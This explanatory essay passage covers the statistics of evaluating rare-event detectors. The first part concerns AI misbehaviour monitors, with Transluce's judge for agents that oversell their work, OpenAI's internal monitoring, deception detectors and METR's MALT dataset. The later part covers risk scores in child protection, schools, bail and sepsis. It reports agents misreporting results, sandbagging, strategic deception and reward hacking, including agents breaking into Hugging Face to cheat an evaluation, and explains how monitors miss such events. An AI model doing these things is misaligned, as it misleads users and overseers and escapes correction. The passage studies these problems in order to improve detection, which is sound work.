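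This procedure mainly guards against false positives, the researchers' chief worry. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of overselling. Even if the judge had raised no false alarms in those 100 sessions, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3 ÷ n rule, which is higher than the rate the study set out to measure.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Let π be the true rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The share of sessions that the judge flags is

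q = s × π + f × (1 − π)

and solving for the true rate gives

π = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Transluce did not publish error rates for its judge, so the table uses an assumed sensitivity of 90% and several false positive rates, with q = 1.8%.

| Judge's false positive rate | Share of flags that are false | Corrected rate of severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.9% |
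| 1.5% | 83% | 0.3% |

If a judge wrongly flagged one clean session in 100, more than half of its findings here would be mistakes, even though that error rate would be excellent for most purposes. At a false positive rate of 1.8%, all of its findings could be mistakes.

Most of the severe overselling that the judge found in 1.8% of public sessions is probably real. The judge marked 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe overselling, or between two and five of 3,627. Even if all of those verdicts were wrong, the judge's false positive rate on these sessions would be below about 0.3% after allowing for chance. If the rate was no higher on the public sessions, at most about one in six severe verdicts there was false. The rate could be higher there, because the public sessions come from many users with more elaborate instructions, which give a judge more to misread.

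The true rate could well be higher. The rubric required strong evidence before the judge marked a case as severe, and the researchers found that lies by omission were hard to catch. With a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.3%, the corrected rate would be 3.0%. The researchers also warn against comparing models, because the models had worked on different tasks.

### OpenAI's alerts and its staff's reports

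OpenAI monitors far more sessions. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, was reviewing 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

Assuming 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. Its false positive rate at that level can't be much higher than this, or there would have been more alerts. A rate of 1% would have produced about 200,000.

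The count is much weaker evidence about missed events. If one session in 10,000 had contained misbehaviour of moderate severity, there would have been 2,000 events, and 1,000 alerts could have covered at most half of them. If the rate had been 0.1%, the rate of severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions, the alerts could have covered at most 5%. OpenAI's agents may have behaved better than that, or OpenAI may define moderate severity more strictly. The number of alerts is consistent with either explanation, and also with a monitor that misses most events.

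The absence of alerts at the highest level is limited as evidence in the same way. By the 3 ÷ n rule, such alerts occur in fewer than three sessions per 20 million. But if the monitor caught only one in ten of the events that should trigger them, those events could be ten times as frequent. Past counts also apply only to the models and tasks they came from. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

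As evidence that the monitor missed little, OpenAI pointed out that it had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, and other cases they had not reported. This is weak evidence. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, and employees notice and report 50 of them. If the monitor flags those 50 and 200 of the other 950, it has caught every reported case but only 250 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of 25%. Employees tend to notice misbehaviour with visible effects, such as a deleted file, and a monitor that reads the whole session will easily find the same cases. The comparison does show how much employees miss, since in this example they noticed only 50 of the 250 cases the monitor found.

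In July 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a fair test of whether the new system improves on the old, but it too uses only misbehaviour that somebody had already found.

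OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system in which activation probes are followed by a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. Such layers can solve much of the false-alarm problem. Suppose a probe with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% passes its flags to a reviewer that keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Together they would have a sensitivity of 86% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. At one event in 10,000 sessions, their PPV would be 46%, compared with 0.9% for the probe alone.

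That calculation holds only if the reviewer makes its mistakes on different sessions from the probe. If the two tend to make mistakes on the same sessions, and the reviewer keeps 10% of the false flags, the PPV falls to 8%. Each added layer also misses some events, and later layers cannot recover events that the first one missed.

OpenAI's post also lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests. Audits that include unflagged sessions can reveal missed events, much as opening passed-over cases at random would for the office, but when events are rare, auditors must read many sessions. If they read 3,000 unflagged sessions at random and find nothing, the rate of missed events could still be 0.1%, or 20,000 events in 20 million sessions. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would require reading 300,000 sessions and finding nothing. Auditors can do better by reading more of the sessions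 that scored just below the cut-off and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, provided missed events tend to score higher than ordinary sessions.

### When nobody can label the events

All these calculations assume that someone can tell an event from a non-event. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples they would need to evaluate a deception detector. They worry most about strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. To label an answer as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

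Smith and colleagues describe three ways labels can go wrong. First, a behaviour may look strategic when it is only a trained reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice misleads her, but probably without trying to influence what she believes. Second, a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part, and many test sets, including the probe study's, rely on such scenarios. Third, the prompt may have changed what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is honest in context.

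If they are right, an AUC of 0.98 on such a test measures how well the probe detects the kind of answers in the test, some of which may not be strategic deception. The probe also gives high scores to honest answers in the same scenarios, which fits this worry. A researcher could check whether a behaviour is strategic by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the model adapts, but each case needs careful study, and a test set needs hundreds of cases.

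Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could label answers using the model's written reasoning, which they think is sound for current models but may not remain so. Researchers could also look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them, train models to deceive, or collect cases from real use. Or they could train a detector on simple cases and hope it works on complex ones, as has often happened in machine learning. Smith and colleagues find value in all of these methods but don't expect them to be enough.

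The argument is strongest for monitors meant to catch a model that hides its aims, and weaker for monitors of harmful conduct. Transluce's rubric for overselling avoids most of the difficulty because it depends on whether a reasonable user would be misled, given what the agent's own tools had reported, and not on whether the agent lied on purpose. The reward hacking that Goodfire's probes detect (earning a high score by cheating) may also be easier to label, because the record of an agent's actions often shows the cheating.

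Real examples are scarce even for misbehaviour that people can label. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, released MALT, a dataset of agent sessions for testing monitors. Some of the misbehaviour in it arose naturally, and some came from agents prompted to misbehave. METR warns that the natural examples are few, lack diversity and include no severe sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and that the prompted examples are often obvious.

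By the 3 ÷ n rule, a monitor that catches all of 20 natural examples of one kind of misbehaviour could still miss about one in seven cases of that kind. Those examples also provide no evidence about kinds that nobody has seen yet. METR therefore considers strong performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks, and offers the dataset as one part of a wider assessment.

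## What happened when such tools were put to use

In the office's past records, the 2,000 cases the tool selects include 57 more events than the 2,000 the staff selected. The gain would be smaller in practice. If the staff followed the tool in half of the cases where it disagreed with them, they would reach about 28 more events. If acting on a case then prevented one event in five, the office would have about six fewer events among its 10,000 cases. The office can't estimate either proportion from past records, because the staff had never seen the scores and nobody had compared similar cases with and without the action.

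*Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk scores in criminal justice, separates three questions that can have different answers: whether a score predicts the outcome, whether it does so better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they can see it. The review concludes that the scores do predict, but that giving them to courts has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

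### Risk and benefit

Net benefit gives every true flag the same value, which assumes that acting helps every event case equally. Risk is the chance of an event if nobody acts. Benefit is how far acting lowers that chance, and the people at highest risk need not be the ones with the most to gain. Suppose the office's action prevents only 10% of events in the top tier, where many problems have gone too far, but 40% in the next tier:

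| Tier | Risk without action | Share of events prevented | Events prevented by 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 9.4% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Next 15% | 4.0% | 40% | 8.0 |

With 500 places, the office would prevent more events by skipping its highest-risk cases. A score that put the second tier first would have a lower AUC than the office's tool but would be more useful. If the action prevented the same share of events in every tier, ranking by risk would give the same order as ranking by benefit.

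No record shows the same case both with and without the action, so estimating the action's benefit requires comparing similar groups, ideally formed at random. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of a bail score in Utah to work out how a ranking by benefit could replace one based on risk alone. The paper scores defendants by the expected value of each decision a judge could make.

### Five evaluations of tools in use

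Most evaluations measure what people decided after seeing a score. Few measure what happened to the people the decisions were about.

| Setting | Design | Base rate | How well the score ranked cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection, Colorado | Randomised trial, 4,681 children | 2.2% removed from home during the trial | AUC 0.76 | Injury-related hospital visits down 29%, investigations unchanged |
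| Child protection, Allegheny County | Before and after, 79,725 reports | 5.4% removed within three months | AUC 0.74 to 0.76 | Racial gap in investigations down 3.3 points |
| Child protection, a western US county | Morning against afternoon meetings, about 130,000 records | About 2% removed within two years | AUC 0.76 | Small changes in decisions, which faded |
| School dropout, Wisconsin | Students just above and below a cut-off | About 10% did not graduate on time | 30% of the high-risk group did not graduate on time, against 3% of the low-risk group | Graduation up 5% (95% interval −2% to 12%) |
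| Bail, Dane County, Wisconsin | Randomised trial, 1,891 cases | 5% violent crime, 18% missed court, 25% any new crime | AUC 0.64 to 0.66 for violence, in another study | No change in the judge's error rate |

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that a tool helped comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study done with a large Colorado county. Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and chose about 30%. The tool estimated each child's chance of being removed from home within two years, mostly from the family's history with child protection, and did not use the new allegation.

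Grimon and Mills randomised by household. For half of the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score most prominent, and for the rest they saw no score. Children stayed in their assigned group if someone reported them again. The workers knew about the trial and were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

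The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records and measured health for the 3,431 who entered in the first year. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 injury-related visits each. Access to the scores lowered that average by 0.06, or 29% (95% interval about 6% to 51%). The share of children in the worst 1% of a combined index of harm fell from about 1.6% to 0.5%.

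Teams that saw a score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. When teams had seen a score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool. Notes from the meetings show that teams with a score paid more attention to the new allegation. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time for what the caller had reported.

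If that explanation is right, no calculation on past data could have predicted the gain. The AUC and net benefit both evaluate a tool by the cases it flags, but these workers made better use of information the tool lacked. Grimon and Mills also estimate that requiring an investigation of every child above a certain score would probably not have helped, because workers were good at recognising high-scoring children who were in little danger.

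These results call for caution. Grimon and Mills chose the first-year group after registering their plan, although the full sample gave similar results. Many injuries have nothing to do with maltreatment, and visits that doctors coded as maltreatment were too rare to show whether maltreatment had changed. There were 0.013 such visits per child in the group without scores. The estimated fall was 0.0014, and the interval runs from a fall of three quarters to a rise of a half. However, visits for cancer and COVID-19, which the tool should not affect, did not change, which makes it less likely that families had simply become more reluctant to go to hospital.

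The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimated a lifetime benefit of $5 million by counting each of about 20 children kept out of the worst 1% as a prevented case of maltreatment. That assumption is generous, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if only two of the 20 were prevented cases.

### Similar tools without randomisation

Allegheny County began giving its hotline screeners a risk score in August 2016, without a control group. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the change with about 34,000 reported after it, allowing for existing trends. They counted an investigation as warranted if it led to further action or was followed by a new report within 60 days. The share of investigations that met this test rose after the change, but part of the increase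 faded. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, and the rate of investigation, which had been falling, stopped falling.

The county changed other rules at the same time. It had required screeners to send someone to see any family with a child under seven, and it lowered that limit to four. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of such changes.

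*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a longer period and asks a narrower question. Two of its three authors had helped to build the tool. Screeners may decide not to investigate neglect reports, and the paper compares how often they investigated those involving Black children and those involving White children. Before the tool, the rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children. The tool narrowed the gap by 3.3 points. The effect was largest at scores of 18 to 20, where the county investigates by default and a supervisor has to approve any exception. In Colorado, by contrast, screeners received the score only as information, with no default attached.

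Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer missed cases, in which screeners did not investigate a report and the child went into foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports involving White children and from 30.2 to 27.0 per 1,000 involving Black children. But a general decline in removals to foster care could explain all of this fall. The county must investigate every report of abuse, so the tool played no part in deciding whether to investigate them, yet removals after abuse reports also fell, from about 5.8% to 4.3% for White children and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black children.

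The evidence on unnecessary investigations is better. The share of neglect reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% in both groups, while that share rose among abuse reports.

A county in the western United States introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Its computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this accident to estimate the tool's effect. Past screening decisions there had failed to predict which children would be removed within two years, and choosing by the score would have done better. But teams that could see the score investigated only somewhat fewer low-risk families and sent more families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. Decisions on higher-risk families did not change, and the effects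 faded over time.

Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. The records don't show which meetings were in the morning and which in the afternoon before the tool arrived, so some of the measured effect may reflect earlier differences. The tool may also have helped even though decisions changed little. The Colorado teams' investigation rates barely changed either, and the benefit there appeared only in hospital records, which Haim and Vaithianathan did not have.

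### A warning system without a defined action

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk estimate for every middle-school student. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed the system's records on more than 200,000 students. The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

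Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of the high-risk label by comparing students whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off, who were nearly alike apart from the label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the interval of −2% to 12% includes zero. The comparison applies only to students near the cut-off, so it can't show whether the label helped those at the greatest risk.

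The result was probably weak because the label didn't lead to any particular help. The state recommended that schools look first at high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave no firm guidance on how to help them and didn't collect systematic records of what schools did. About two thirds of schools regularly logged on to the system, but without those records, nobody can tell whether the help didn't work or students never received any.

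Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Within a school, a student's test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation, while differences between schools were large. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. They argue that choosing students by their school and district would have improved graduation at least as much as the individual scores did. The argument depends on help working equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If help worked best for a few students whom a teacher could identify, individual information would matter more.

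Earlier randomised trials of such systems were also disappointing. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

### A risk score shown to a judge

The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula then converts the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail. In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment. The judge also had other information and could ignore the recommendation.

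Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The published counts give the following picture:

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and assessment disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

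The judge moved a little towards the recommendations but required bail about as often, and the error rate did not change significantly. An error means requiring bail from someone who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature, or releasing someone who then caused trouble.

Selective labels make such errors hard to measure, but randomisation makes it possible to compare them between the two groups. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would reoffend if released. If fewer released people reoffend in one group, the judge must have required bail from correspondingly more of the people who would have reoffended. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors without knowing the total in either group.

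No group of defendants had their cases decided by the assessment alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have compared with the judge. Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail. For violent crime, the judge did better than the assessment whenever an unnecessary bail order counted at least 0.35 times as much as a missed crime, a threshold probability of 26%. At lower thresholds, the data were insufficient to tell which was better. An open language model, Llama 3, given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge.

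These interim results come from one county and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. Another judge might have relied more on the score or known less without it. Even so, the best rule they found for when to show the assessment, limited to people with high scores on all three risks, lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

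### Sepsis alerts

Epic, an electronic health records company, built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model went into wide use before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not assume that a result from elsewhere applied to its own patients.

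Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's data and uses a standard definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model's PPV was still low, and it produced many alerts. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, plan for false alarms and silence some alerts.

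Repeated scoring causes more false alarms per patient than the false positive rate for a single score suggests. Suppose a model scores a patient 100 times during a stay, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the scores were independent, 63% of patients without sepsis would set off at least one alarm. Real scores for the same patient are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, but a hospital still needs to know the number of alarms per patient and per shift. It would also take a trial to show whether patients recover more often when staff receive the alerts, because these validation results don't measure that.

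### An order of tests

The cheapest checks should come first, because if a tool fails one, the expensive ones are unnecessary. An organisation like the office could proceed as follows.

1. Name the action and its threshold. The office writes down what staff will do after a flag, what that costs, and the range of thresholds that reasonable people would accept. It stops if nobody can do this. Wisconsin's system would have stopped here.
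2. Measure the base rate and the past decisions. Where outcomes are missing for passed-over cases, staff open a random sample of them. The office stops if the average risk is so far above the threshold that it should act on everyone, or if even a perfect tool would add too little to the staff's results to cover its cost.
3. Build the tier table, using cases that the developers did not use. The office stops if no tier of useful size reaches the threshold once chance is allowed for, or if a one-line rule produces an equally good table. Its own top tier, with a rate between 6.8% and 12.0%, passes at a threshold of 5% and fails at 15%.
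4. Compute net benefit against current practice, acting on everyone and acting on no one. The office stops if the tool isn't ahead across the whole range of thresholds, or if its lead is smaller than its running cost. At a threshold of 5%, the tool scores 24 net true flags and the staff −53. At 10%, the tool's score of 6 could easily be due to chance.
5. Run the tool silently on new cases. Staff work as before and nobody sees the scores, so the scores can't influence the outcomes. The office stops if the event rate among flagged cases falls below the threshold, or if there are more flags than staff could handle. A silent run would have exposed the first sepsis model in the hospitals where it did no better than chance.
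6. Randomise which cases staff see scores for, and measure the outcome that matters as well as the decisions. The office stops using the tool if the trial rules out a gain large enough to pay for it.

The Colorado trial is a reason not to apply the early rules too mechanically. Its tool helped without changing how many high-scoring children the teams investigated, and a net benefit calculation would not have counted that help. A tool that narrowly fails the fourth test may still deserve a small trial if it is cheap and harmless, but not if it can lead to detention or removal.

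### How many cases a trial needs

A trial of a rare outcome has to be very large. Let p₁ be the event rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power.

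Suppose 200 of the office's 10,000 cases would have an event if nobody acted, and that acting prevents one event in five. Acting on the staff's choices reaches 50 events and prevents 10 of them, which leaves a rate of 1.90%. Acting on the tool's choices reaches 107 and prevents about 21, which leaves 1.786%. The difference is 0.114 percentage points, so

7.85 × (0.01864 + 0.01754) ÷ 0.00114² ≈ 219,000 cases per group

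or about 437,000 in total. At 10,000 cases a year, the trial would take 44 years. If staff followed the tool in only half of the cases where they disagreed with it, the difference would halve and the trial would need about four times as many cases.

The same formula explains why Grimon and Mills could not draw a conclusion about visits coded as maltreatment. To detect a 29% fall from a rate of 1.3%, they would have needed about 24,000 children, seven times as many as they had. Randomising whole households raises the required number further, because siblings tend to have similar outcomes.

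The office could make a trial feasible by narrowing the question and by pooling cases with other offices. The trial could test only whether the action works on flagged cases, by randomly choosing which of the top 5% to act on. Detecting a fall from 9.4% to 7.5% would then take about 6,900 cases, which one office would flag in 14 years and five offices together in under three. If the trial includes only cases that staff had passed over, nobody loses help they would otherwise have received.

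The office could instead measure a more common outcome related to the rare one, as Grimon and Mills did with injuries. The trial would then need far fewer cases, but the office would have to show that the more common outcome is a good proxy for the rare one.
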